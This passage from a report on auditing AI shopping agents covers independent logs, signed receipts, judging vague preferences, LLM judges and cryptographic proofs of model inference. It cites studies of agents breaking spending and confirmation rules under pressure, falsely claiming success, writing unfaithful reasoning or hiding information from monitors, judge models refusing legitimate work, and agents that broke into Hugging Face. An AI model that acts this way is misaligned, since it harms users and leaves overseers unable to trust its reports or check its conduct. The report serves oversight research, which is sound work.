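Dai and colleagues also gave an attacking model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add one false passage to each of 100 records. All 65 attempts that used new text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine passage succeeded, because the software checked only whether the passage had ever occurred. In a shopping log, such a repeat could make one order look like two. A one-line fix that let each genuine passage count only once stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but caused a few false alarms on one harness.

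The ledger's reliability also depends on who runs it. The experiment assumed an honest operator, but an operator who controlled both accounts could make them agree. The tests covered short programming tasks under a single operator, so the detection rates may not apply to purchases or emails.

### Comparing the log with what changed

An auditor can also compare a log with the state of the world before and after a run. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines such a test for a fixed set of data. Every change in the data must match a logged action that someone approved and the agent carried out, and every such entry must match a change. For the racket errand, the auditor would compare the agent's log with the shop's list of orders:

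- If the shop has an order that is missing from the log, the agent acted outside the log or somebody else used the buyer's account.
- If the log has an order that the shop lacks, the harness recorded a purchase that never happened.
- If the log has racket-5512 and the shop has racket-5530, the approved action and the real one had different targets.

An auditor can learn from a mismatch where to look, but may not learn who was at fault, as with the fourth email in Zhao's example. A match can also hide a problem. The version of this test in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) compares only the type of action and its target. An order for racket-5512 at $320 would match a log entry for the same racket at $259, so an auditor checking the limit would have to compare amounts as well. The test also can't detect an agent that copies private files, because reading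 them leaves the data unchanged.

### Who could keep the second record?

A second writer is a party outside the operator's control, or at least outside the harness, that keeps its own record of the same actions. The parties that could do this see different parts of the racket errand.

| Event | Gateway | Model provider | The shop | Buyer's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racket order | Yes, if the request passed through it | As the harness described it | Yes | Only if the agent ran there |
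| An order from another shop | Yes, if the request passed through it | Only if it appeared in the exchange with the model | No | Only if the agent ran there |
| An attempt the harness blocked | Probably not | Yes, if the model asked for it | No | Perhaps, if the agent ran there |
| The promised delivery date | Yes, if it can read the page | As the harness passed it on | Yes | Yes, if it can read the page |

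**A gateway** is a server that all of an agent's outgoing requests must pass through. It can record where each request went and when, as well as the contents if it can decrypt the traffic. It can't record anything sent by another route.

The operator usually owns the gateway and benefits from a record that clears its agent. For this reason, *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) places several systems that sign records at a gateway or proxy on the operator's side. Such a gateway can protect an operator against an agent manipulated by hidden instructions, but it offers little to a buyer who suspects the operator. An option for independent third parties to sign records was planned for one of the products, Pipelock, but had not been released when Figuera wrote.

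The model provider receives every request from the harness and produces every reply. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and each matched the ledger exactly. An operator who rewrote the ledger could not have changed those copies. When the researchers added the two remaining harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, and all 426 matched.

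The provider has a record of the model's requests, but it depends on the harness for information about what happened next. The operator is also the provider's customer, and may be able to decide whether the provider keeps a copy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible customers that the company keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. This protects confidentiality, but it leaves auditors without a provider's copy for comparison.

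**The shop**, or any other service the agent deals with, knows what it received and how it responded. Figuera proposes Sello, a system in which each service signs a receipt for the agent's request, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a witnessed Merkle tree log. The operator has neither the service's signing key nor the owner's decryption key, so it cannot forge or read a receipt. Making a receipt takes about half a millisecond. A receipt's standard fields hold only hashes of the request and the response, so it would not show the price unless the shop added it.

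A shop can sign only for what happened there, so if the agent bought the bag from a shop that did not use Sello, no receipt would exist. A log operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and the buyer could verify each of the ten without learning about the rest. Figuera also concedes that no service had adopted the system and that services currently have no reason to.

The shop wants the sale to stand, so it might dispute the buyer's claim that it promised delivery by Friday. Its signature is strong evidence when it confirms something against the shop's interest, such as a promise the shop failed to keep.

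de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in *Get In, Decide, Prove*, set out what each kind of commercial record can prove. Besides the merchant's signature, there is the payment processor's record, which shows the amount, the payee, the time and whether the payment went through. A carrier's scan shows a delivery event. An outside party that captured the web page could show which terms the shop displayed, though not whether the shop honoured them.

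The same researchers examined an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service, and saw no merchant-signed offer before purchase at any of them. The agent's own record was therefore the only evidence of the terms it had relied on. The researchers stopped before checkout, and a completed purchase might have produced better evidence. But the agent decides before checkout whether an offer meets the user's instructions.

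**The user's own device** is the log writer most closely aligned with her interests. If the agent runs on her computer, a recorder in the operating system can log the programs it starts, the files it opens and the connections it makes. According to *AgentSight* (2025), ordinary agent logs miss actions outside the agent's own process, while system recorders capture those actions but not the instruction behind them, so a harmless file deletion and a malicious one can look alike.

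Newer tools try to connect the two. *AgentLoupe* (2026) reads the exchange with the model before it is encrypted and labels the files and connections that result. It can then trace an action back to the exchange that caused it, even if the action is delayed or carried out by a separate program. The paper reports that *AgentSight* could not do this. *AgentLoupe* slows the system by less than 8% on average. None of this helps if the agent runs on the operator's servers, because her laptop can then record only the chat.

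Her device isn't neutral either, since a shop could suspect her of editing the record before asking for a refund, and an agent with enough control over the computer might edit it too. *CATP* (2026) describes signed receipts that a user's machine produces for permission decisions, but acknowledges that a receipt cannot by itself prove that the machine recorded those decisions accurately.

A user who receives a copy of the operator's log still relies on the operator to write it. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains how a firm can have events from Cowork, an agent for office work, sent to its own systems as they happen. Anthropic could not later edit the firm's copy, but its software still writes the events, so anything it fails to report is missing from the copy too. In current versions, the events also omit prompt text and tool inputs unless the firm chooses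 to include them.

### Collusion and common ownership

A second record is useful only if its writer would not leave out the same things as the writer of the first. Figuera's system assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. If all of them colluded with the operator, they could agree on a false history and the receipts would support it.

Hiding a purchase is harder when more parties are involved. To hide the $120 bag, the operator would need the shop, the card company and the carrier to stay silent. Other facts are known to fewer parties. If a shop paid the operator commission for steering buyers to expensive rackets, neither would have much reason to preserve evidence that the agent had found a cheaper one.

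Parties that look separate may also belong to the same company. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces that business customers can retrieve server-held transcripts of sessions with two of its agents, including prompts, responses and tool calls. Anthropic makes both the model and the harness, and it keeps the transcript. Comparing the transcript with a separately written log could still catch an accidental gap like the one in SWE-agent, because two programs may fail in different ways. But a match between them would be weak evidence that Anthropic had not deliberately left something out.

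Coverage is also limited. At launch, the transcripts left out Claude Code on the web and sessions that ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. An auditor who found no transcript would first have to find out how the agent had been run. According to Anthropic's documentation, customers can also delete content through the same system, so a missing session might have an innocent explanation.

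Logs kept by separate companies are not necessarily independent evidence. If a gateway company simply stored whatever the harness sent it, the two logs would always agree, even when the harness sent false information. An auditor has to check where each logging system got its information, as well as who owns the system.

Current guidance mostly leaves logging to the parties being audited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* asks the developers of agents to build the logs and the companies that deploy them to configure and protect them. Where several agents work together, it makes whoever runs the coordinating system responsible for keeping their logs consistent. It also asks developers to let users inspect what an agent did for them.

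Zhao proposes that guidance require every deployment to name a second writer for each type of consequential action and to reconcile the two records routinely. To limit the loss of privacy, the second record would hold only the fields needed to check the first. For the racket errand, the shop could be the second writer for the order and the card issuer for the charge. The delivery date displayed at checkout is harder to verify, because only the shop and the agent saw it, and the shop may have failed to deliver by then.

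## How can preferences that are not precise rules be checked?

A second record can confirm which racket the agent bought, but a product number and a price don't show whether it is flimsy. The buyer's mandate has no constraint for flimsiness, and she also has preferences she never typed.

Some of her wording is vague. "Nothing flimsy" clearly rules out a plastic toy racket and clearly allows a professional's racket, but many rackets fall in between. The easiest remedy is for the agent to ask her before buying. If it asks whether an aluminium frame is all right and she agrees, an auditor can compare her answer with the product's description. *RealWorldShop* (2026), which tests shopping agents in conversation, sets out a policy of this kind, under which the agent should ask when something essential is missing, such as a budget, a size or the intended use, and recommend a product only if it meets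 the user's firm limits.

Other preferences go unstated. The buyer didn't say that the racket was for an adult, or that she would want to be able to return it. *AcCoRD* (2026) tests whether agents can draw out such preferences from a simulated shopper who has some wishes that no available product can meet. A log can show an auditor whether the agent asked, but not what the buyer would have answered. It would be unfair to hold an agent to a preference that the buyer first mentions in her complaint, so a fairer test is whether a competent shop assistant would have asked about it.

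Stated preferences can also conflict. Suppose a user with a $300 limit asks for a sturdy racket and Friday delivery but doesn't rank the two. The only sturdy racket under $300 arrives on Monday, and the one that would arrive on Friday has a thin frame. The agent should ask her which preference matters more. If it picks a racket without asking, an auditor can criticize it for not asking but has no rule for judging the choice itself.

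### The wrong charger

An agent can keep within every signed limit and still serve the user badly. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that replaces a laptop charger. The mandate lists approved shops and sets a $60 limit. The agent pays $45 at an approved shop, which ships exactly what the agent ordered. But the user needed a 100-watt charger, and this one supplies 65 watts. The payment was valid and the shop did nothing wrong, so the user would have no grounds to reverse the payment through a card dispute.

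RAILS calls this the agentic clearing problem: no neutral mechanism determines whether an agent did what the user delegated, who is responsible if it didn't, and what should happen to the money. Under the paper's proposed protocol, also called RAILS, the parties sign a statement of the task before the purchase, with acceptance criteria that here include the wattage, and set a minimum grade of evidence. The agent's own report has the lowest grade, a receipt from a system with no stake in the outcome has a higher one, and a cryptographic proof has the highest.

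After the purchase, several checkers compare the evidence with the criteria, and each records which evidence it used. The protocol ignores any checker that relied on evidence below the minimum. In the example, a language model approves the purchase based on the agent's report that the charger matches the request, so its verdict doesn't count. A program that reads an outside product specification finds that the charger is 65 watts, but the criteria require 100. RAILS then instructs the payment network to hold the payment or, if the network can, start reversing it.

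The main theorem is that no significant payment settles on evidence weaker than the agreed minimum. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that this follows directly from the rule that discards weaker evidence. The theorem doesn't show that the verdict is correct.

The example also works only because somebody wrote "100 watts" into the criteria. Like AP2, RAILS doesn't protect a user whose agent drafts the wrong terms. Its designers accept that some subjective tasks can't be reduced to criteria, and that clearing adds little when the buyer can easily check the result herself. RAILS is therefore most useful for requirements that are definite but missing from the payment mandate, such as a wattage or a delivery date. It could handle "nothing flimsy" only after someone had done the hard part of translating it into, say, a frame material and a minimum warranty.

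### How often agents break limits they were given

The charger example is hypothetical, but researchers have measured how often agents break explicit rules. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in five simulated economic scenarios. The share of violations in the rule-breaking category ranged from 2.7% for GLM-5 to 54.6% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model. It was 3.5% for GPT-5.4 and 22.3% for GPT-5.4-mini, so it matters which version an operator runs.

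Privacy, which requires more judgment about context, was difficult for all eight models. The lowest violation rate was 17.7%, and GLM-5, which followed the rules best, had the highest at 41.7%. An agent's good record on price limits is therefore not evidence that it handles less precise preferences well.

The user's behaviour during a task also affects whether an agent follows its constraints. Developers make agents persistent so that they finish long tasks. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave four models tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented constraint. Persistence raised the violation rate from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high whether the user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust in the agent. It fell to roughly its original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing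 the next.

The racket buyer is a silent user because she types her request and leaves. These rates would usually overstate her risk, since most errands can be completed within their limits. But her errand becomes one of these impossible tasks if no decent racket under $300 can arrive by Friday.

Customers can also push an agent into breaking a rule. In *Concordat* (2026), a customer-service agent had to get an explicit yes before changing anything. With cooperative customers, it always did. When customers pressured it, it made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. A redesigned agent, which could not use the tools for making changes until the customer said yes, made no unconfirmed changes. When a preference can be turned into a precondition like this, preventing violations is easier than judging them afterwards.

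The benchmark's ordinary scoring missed many of these violations. In the first set of Haiku runs under pressure, 8 of the 13 runs with violations still received full marks because the database ended in the expected state. *Agentic Commerce World* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated market where buying and selling agents negotiate. Ten models produced 861 imperfect runs on one set of tasks, and 99 of those ended in the same state as a perfect run of the same task. A user who looked only at the final order in those 99 runs would have seen nothing to complain about.

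*TurnFlow* (2026) includes a conversation in which a user had a firm cap of $750 for a camera, and only a Canon at $679 fitted. A Google model first called the Canon tempting, but later recommended buying a Fujifilm used or refurbished. The only Fujifilm price in the conversation was $899, so the recommendation met the cap only by assuming a discount that nobody had offered. A mandate with that cap would have stopped the purchase, but the model could still have given the bad advice.

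### The agent's reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in a text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. A trace for the racket order might read "the frame is thin, but this is the only one that arrives by Friday". That would explain how the agent handled the conflict, if the words reflect what drove the choice.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question. They pick out the cases in which the hint changed the answer and count how often the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, is the usual starting point. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that earlier tests found rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions with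 six kinds of hint, such as ones that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. The rate varied with the model's design, its training and the kind of hint, so a good result for one model doesn't show that another will do well. In a shop, a "bestseller" badge could act as a hint. An agent might choose the $229 racket because of the badge but write only about the racket's frame.

A trace can mislead in several ways, which Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match with different tests:

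- The model may settle on an answer first and then compose a justification. Planted hints can expose this.
- It may need to write the text in order to work out the answer, even though the words don't describe the calculation. Researchers look for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether performance suffers as expected.
- It may hide information in its choice of words. If rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning makes the model perform worse, the exact wording was doing hidden work.

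No leading developer reports a full set of these tests. Existing disclosures suggest that traces are becoming harder to rely on. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease" in how well others could monitor its reasoning. The model can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning, and it is considerably better than its predecessors at controlling what it writes when told to. Google DeepMind also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than earlier models, though it found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models.

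If an agent's reasoning trace contains "the limit is $300, but she probably won't mind $320", an auditor has good evidence that the agent knew the limit and ignored it. A trace with no such admission is only weak evidence of good conduct. OpenAI has said that its monitoring of reasoning, had it been running, would probably have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But if developers penalize a model for what appears in its reasoning, the model may learn to hide its intentions while behaving as before, which would make its traces less reliable as evidence.

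The buyer would probably not receive the raw trace anyway. Developers have reasons to withhold it. For example, competitors could train their own models on it. Davies and Bearman recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

### Judging the log against the instruction

A person can instead read the log and decide whether the agent did what the user asked. Because people are slow and expensive, another language model increasingly does this review, and the results depend heavily on the information that model is given.

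Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four kinds of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A model that judged runs from only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the corresponding clean runs at the same rates because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these kinds and none of 100 clean runs.

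Real failures are harder to detect than planted ones. When Advani asked models to separate false claims of success from true ones in customer-service conversations, no set-up scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This held even when the judging model was given the full task specification, which was more than the agent had received.

The highest agreement figures come from tasks with fairly definite requirements. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) asks agents to fill a basket within a budget while making the best use of coupons. Its model judges agreed with experts about 97% of the time, and ordinary code did part of the checking. In *iOSWorld* (2026), which tests phone agents, a judge that read the whole log also agreed well with people. When they disagreed on individual criteria, the judge was too lenient in 79 cases and too strict in 69. A second judge, which rated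 the steps separately, was clearly more lenient than the human raters.

A high agreement rate can also be misleading when both checks reject most answers. *AgentLTL* (2026) reports that a model judge and a formal check of the log agreed on whether the agent's answer was properly supported in 77.6% of 1,917 runs. But the judge approved only 6.4% of the answers and the formal check only 20.9%. Two judges approving answers at random at those rates would agree on about 75% of the runs, mostly by rejecting the same answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.09, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The figures also imply that only about four in ten of the answers the judge approved had passed the formal check.

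When the evidence is weak, the verdict can depend on which model is the judge. In the evaluation of RAILS, nine models read reports of programming work, some of which concealed a defect. When the agent's own report was the only evidence, the share of defective work that each model approved ranged from 0% to 96.7%. Four models approved none of it, but they also refused at least half of the legitimate work, so they were not detecting defects. When given a reliable log that named the failing tests, all nine caught every defect. The cases were synthetic and the evaluators had designed the protocol themselves, but the result should concern users whose operator picks the judge. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* (Sfiris, 2026) cites another simulation in which leading models disagreed about identical shopping conversations.

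An operator that publishes a violation rate based on a model judge should correct that rate for the violations the judge misses, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for agents that handle real transactions. If a judge catches one violation in five and flags 20 of 1,000 orders, all correctly, then about 100 of the orders contain violations.

People also disagree, even about written terms. In their study of merchants' websites, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found an airline that promised cancellation without penalty within 24 hours on one page and excluded part of the fare from refunds on another. They accept that a second reader could reasonably have judged those terms differently.

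To check whether a racket violates a buyer's instruction to buy "nothing flimsy", an auditor could show several people the product's description and the buyer's exact words, without telling them which side asked for their judgment. If they all called the racket flimsy, that would be fair evidence of a violation. If they disagreed, the auditor should return "undecidable", since adding more judges would only give a more precise measure of the disagreement.

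### Comparing the choice with the alternatives

The question becomes easier when the auditor can see what else the agent could have bought. Suppose the log included this:

| Racket | Price | Arrives | Warranty | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| racket-5512 | $229 | Friday | 1 year | Bought |
| racket-5530 | $266 | Friday | 2 years | Rejected, total over $300 |
| racket-5547 | $120 | Monday | 2 years | Rejected, too late |

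The agent's choice looks defensible, even if the buyer would have preferred to wait for the third racket. But suppose racket-5547 also arrived on Friday. It would be cheaper, arrive just as soon and have a longer warranty, so nobody could justify the $229 racket by caring more about price, speed or warranty. Economists would call the $229 racket a dominated option. An auditor can identify a dominated choice without knowing how the buyer ranks her preferences, though the agent might still have a good reason that the table leaves out, such as the racket's weight.

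The log needs to include the agent's searches as well as the options as they stood at the time. An agent that looked only at expensive rackets could produce a table in which its choice was the best one listed. Simulations avoid this problem because the researchers have the full catalogue. Fan and colleagues can check an agent's choice against all the matching products among 785,022 listings, but nobody has such a list for a real purchase.

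Shops often publish too little for a fair comparison. The merchant study rated each of a buyer's criteria as settled by the shop's own pages, unsettled, or impossible to observe. None of the four merchants examined in full published enough to confirm that its offer met the buyer's instructions. In a wider automated survey of 330 online stores, the researchers could work out the full price from the published terms at only 18. The automated visits never opened a basket, where tax and delivery charges often first appear, and some sites blocked the visits. An agent that opened a basket might learn more, but it would have to do so at every shop it compared.

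An agent can still reject an offer on partial information. For one resort in the study, the pages left out the basis for tax, so an agent could not tell whether a stay would fit the budget. But the cancellation terms were exact and did not meet the buyer's requirement, which ruled the resort out. A log that recorded this reason would let an auditor check the rejection without knowing the total.

### How stockbrokers handle the same problem

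Stockbrokers have worked under a standard of this kind for decades. A customer who asks a broker to buy shares usually doesn't say where or exactly how, and the broker has a duty of best execution. Under the current Rule 5310 of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, a broker must use reasonable diligence to find the best market, so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-15* (2026) traces the duty partly to the older legal principle that an agent must act in the best interest of the person it represents.

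Judging whether a broker was diligent means weighing several factors rather than applying a formula. These include the size and type of the order, the number of markets the broker checked, how accessible their prices were, and the terms the customer set. A broker that doesn't review every order individually must review its results at least once a quarter, for each security and type of order. It must compare them with what competing markets offered, including markets it doesn't use. A shopping agent would fail a similar test if it searched only shops that paid commission, no matter how well it chose among them.

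Customers can also ask their broker where it sent their orders over the previous six months. Under Rule 606 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 242.606*, the broker must name the venues, disclose whether the customer had chosen them, and say when any resulting trades took place.

The rule also covers "not held" orders, which leave the broker discretion over time and price. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS* explains that customers who place such orders can request details of how the broker routed and executed them. If the broker or customer does little trading of this kind, the shorter disclosure applies instead. According to FINRA's *Disclosure of Routing Information*, brokers have seven business days to deliver the detailed report. It also lists inaccuracies that FINRA has found in the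 separate quarterly reports that brokers publish, so the detailed reports may contain errors too.

Best execution and Rule 606 still apply, but the SEC plans to change related rules. Rule 611 generally requires trading venues to prevent trades at prices worse than the best protected quotation elsewhere. Like the $300 limit, it is a fixed minimum, and a broker can comply with it and still fail the duty of best execution. In June, the SEC proposed scrapping the rule (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). A senior official expects it to end in early 2027 (Gayed, 2026, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*). The duty of best execution would remain.

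Regulators also have their own evidence from the Consolidated Audit Trail, which tracks trading across the US stock and options markets. On 20 November the SEC proposed rescinding the rule that established it, as part of a plan to change how the trail is governed and funded, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

The comparison with shopping has limits. A share of a company is the same wherever a broker buys it, and a public feed carries the best current quotes, whereas rackets differ and have no such feed. But FINRA notes that brokers also trade in markets without a consolidated quote, and it asks them how they judge their results there, so the duty doesn't depend on a perfect benchmark.

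The periodic review may be the most useful part to copy. No one can tell from a single order for a $229 racket whether the agent favours products that earn its operator a commission. But reviewers who examined 10,000 orders might find that it regularly chose such products over cheaper ones that were at least as good on everything the users had asked for. The operator would then have to explain the pattern, and no one would need to define "flimsy".

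## Can compliance be proved without showing the log?

A reviewer who searched 10,000 shopping orders for signs of bias would also learn what thousands of people had bought. The operator might also object to sharing the log, since its method of ranking products may be a trade secret. Commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and trusted execution environments all let someone check a claim about a system without seeing everything behind it. They differ in what they prove, how many resources they require and whom the reviewer still has to trust.

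### Fixing a rule in advance

A commitment lets an operator fix a ranking rule without revealing it. The operator joins the rule to a long random number, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Nobody can read the rule from the hash, and the random number prevents anyone from testing guesses. If the operator later reveals the rule and the number, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that this is the rule it fixed earlier, because the operator can't find a different rule that fits the same hash.

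Kroll and colleagues use commitments to show that an agency applied one rule to everyone. Their main case is the lottery through which the US State Department allocates some visas. In outline, the method works like this:

1. Before it knows who will apply, the agency publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. It applies the rule to each application and publishes a commitment to the data it used.
3. It gives each applicant her result, with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule produces this result from the committed data.
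4. She checks the proof against the commitment that the agency published at the start.

Every proof refers to the same commitment, so an agency that used a harsher rule for one applicant could not give her a valid proof. A court could still order the agency to reveal the rule, and the agency could not hand over a more flattering one. A lottery also needs random numbers that no interested party controls. The agency could commit to a secret number beforehand and combine it with dice thrown in public after applications close.

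A talk on this work, *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning*, describes combining commitments and proofs to build audit logs whose integrity the public can verify. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* applies the same idea to secret court orders for surveillance. Judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove that those actions are consistent with one another. They also compute joint statistics without showing each other the cases.

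The racket buyer wrote her own limit, so a commitment is more useful to her when it covers the operator's choices. If the operator had committed to its ranking rule in October and proved that it used that rule to rank the rackets for every buyer, it could not have moved an expensive racket up the list for her alone. It could still have used a rule that favoured higher-commission rackets for everyone.

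Making a commitment requires computing only one hash. The buyer has to trust the hash function and know that other people saw the same commitment, since an operator could otherwise give each person a different one. A witnessed log solves that problem. Proving that the operator used the rule may require much more computation.

### Proving that the total was under the limit

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, it could show a regulator that the $280 racket order stayed within the buyer's limit without revealing the total or the limit. With selective disclosure, the regulator would have to see both numbers to compare them.

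The buyer's signed mandate contains a commitment to 29999 cents, and the shop's signed basket contains a commitment to 28000. The agent knows both numbers and the random data used to make each commitment. Some kinds of commitment, unlike a plain hash, allow arithmetic on hidden values, so the regulator can subtract one commitment from the other and get a commitment to the difference. The regulator cannot see that the difference is 1999, and the agent only has to prove that it isn't negative.

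The agent can do so by writing the difference in binary and committing separately to each of 15 digits, enough for any difference up to $327.67. It then proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1, and that the digits, multiplied by their place values of 1, 2, 4 and so on, add up to the hidden difference. This sum cannot be negative. For the $320 basket, the difference would be −2001 cents, so no 15 digits would fit.

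To prove that a hidden digit is 0 or 1, the agent sends some scrambled values, the regulator replies with a large random number (the challenge), and the agent must return an answer that fits both. An honest agent can always do this, but a cheating agent would have to guess the challenge beforehand, which is practically impossible. Usually the agent computes the challenge itself by hashing its earlier messages, so the regulator doesn't have to be online and can check the finished proof years later.

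*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes a check of this kind for agents that pay through a blockchain. A program on the blockchain controls the money and releases it only if the agent proves that the user signed a mandate and that the price is within it. Acharya evaluates the design qualitatively and concedes that an agent could still behave badly within its limits. Hiding the price in the proof would also achieve little on an ordinary public blockchain, where anyone can see the amount of each payment.

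The regulator still has to trust whoever signed the two hidden numbers. If the shop signed a commitment to 28000 and then charged the card 32000, the proof would be valid but describe the wrong amount. The card network could catch this by comparing the charge with the commitment.

The proof is small because it covers only 15 digits and a few sums. An operator could reasonably make one for every order. Proving that a particular language model chose the racket is much harder.

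### Proving which model answered

The buyer has reason to care which model the operator runs, because a smaller version may break her limits more often and the operator could save money by quietly using it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) says that users cannot currently check whether a reply came from the model a developer names. A routing service may have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker may have altered the text.

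The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. For each reply, it then proves that these weights, applied to the prompt, produce that reply. To do this, it commits to the intermediate values of the calculation, writes the steps as equations and combines the equations using random challenges. If any value were wrong, the combined equation would almost certainly fail.

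Proving compliance without showing the log is difficult because of the scale. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values for one run of 16,384 tokens (words or parts of words) through a model with 32 billion parameters.

Even so, proving times have fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, plus 986 seconds to generate commitments. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that a later system, zkPyTorch, took 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Proofs on ordinary processors are still slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, took almost nine minutes.

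The two fastest systems for large models are Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg also describes. The method in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead proves only random samples of the calculation.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | One pass | 803 s, plus commitments |
| zkPyTorch | Llama-3, 8 billion | One token | 150 s |
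| Test in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 s on a CPU |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | Windows of 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | About 111 tokens per second |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | Samples from one response | 450 s |

The hardware and the strength of the statement differ from row to row, so the table shows the general trend better than it ranks the systems.

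A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long to produce as the text, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the racket errand needed 20 model calls of that size, the proofs would cost about $1.28 and occupy one graphics processor for half an hour. That is affordable for a $280 order, but each proof is 134.8 MiB, so the buyer would have to download nearly three gigabytes and spend more than six minutes checking the proofs. Solberg accepts that proofs of this size suit an auditor but are impractical to send with every reply.

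Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Each one leaks a little information about the calculation, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. Solberg therefore intends the system for models whose weights are already public.

FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are only about 18.8 MB. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song gives a similar range relative to the time a standard system takes to process the prompt, whereas Solberg compares Sable with a purpose-built engine. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows a window of text. It also doesn't check sampling, the random choice among likely next words, and a reply that someone cut short passes as a shorter reply. Solberg designed Sable to cover the whole reply and the point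 where it stops, and naturally stresses this difference.

Sable and FlashProve both require the provider to serve a slightly different model. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the rounding can change with the hardware or with how many requests the provider handles at once. A proof needs an exact answer, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two other models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics fell by less than two percentage points. The buyer would get a proof about the whole-number version, and the operator would need to publish that version's error rate.

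Song avoids this by leaving the normal model in place and checking sampled blocks of the calculation against a permitted rounding error. The guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the calculation in each category on every reply and still pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, would affect far more than that, and stricter settings are possible but need more samples.

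*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that commits to a run of a 7-billion-parameter model in 5.8 milliseconds and lets a client check a sample in about 12 milliseconds. A full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds on the same model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to a 70-billion-parameter model, but its evidence comes from a single run. Sampling could be a sensible compromise for the racket errand, because an operator that routinely swaps models would have to escape detection thousands of times.

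Providers also change their models often. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that a proof system built for one design doesn't automatically cover another, and that new kinds of layer often need new protocol work.

A regulator may care more about whether a model meets a standard than about any single reply. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a developer commits to a model before the auditor chooses the questions, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer then proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion, counting only the main operations, which are all the prototype covers. The score could measure, for example, how strongly a model favours refusing a harmful request. But unless the operator also proved which model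 wrote each reply, it could pass the test with one model and serve another.

### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that the machine's administrator cannot read or secretly change what runs there. The processor can sign a statement, called an attestation, of which program it loaded. Attestation takes far less computation than a mathematical proof because the computer runs the program only once.

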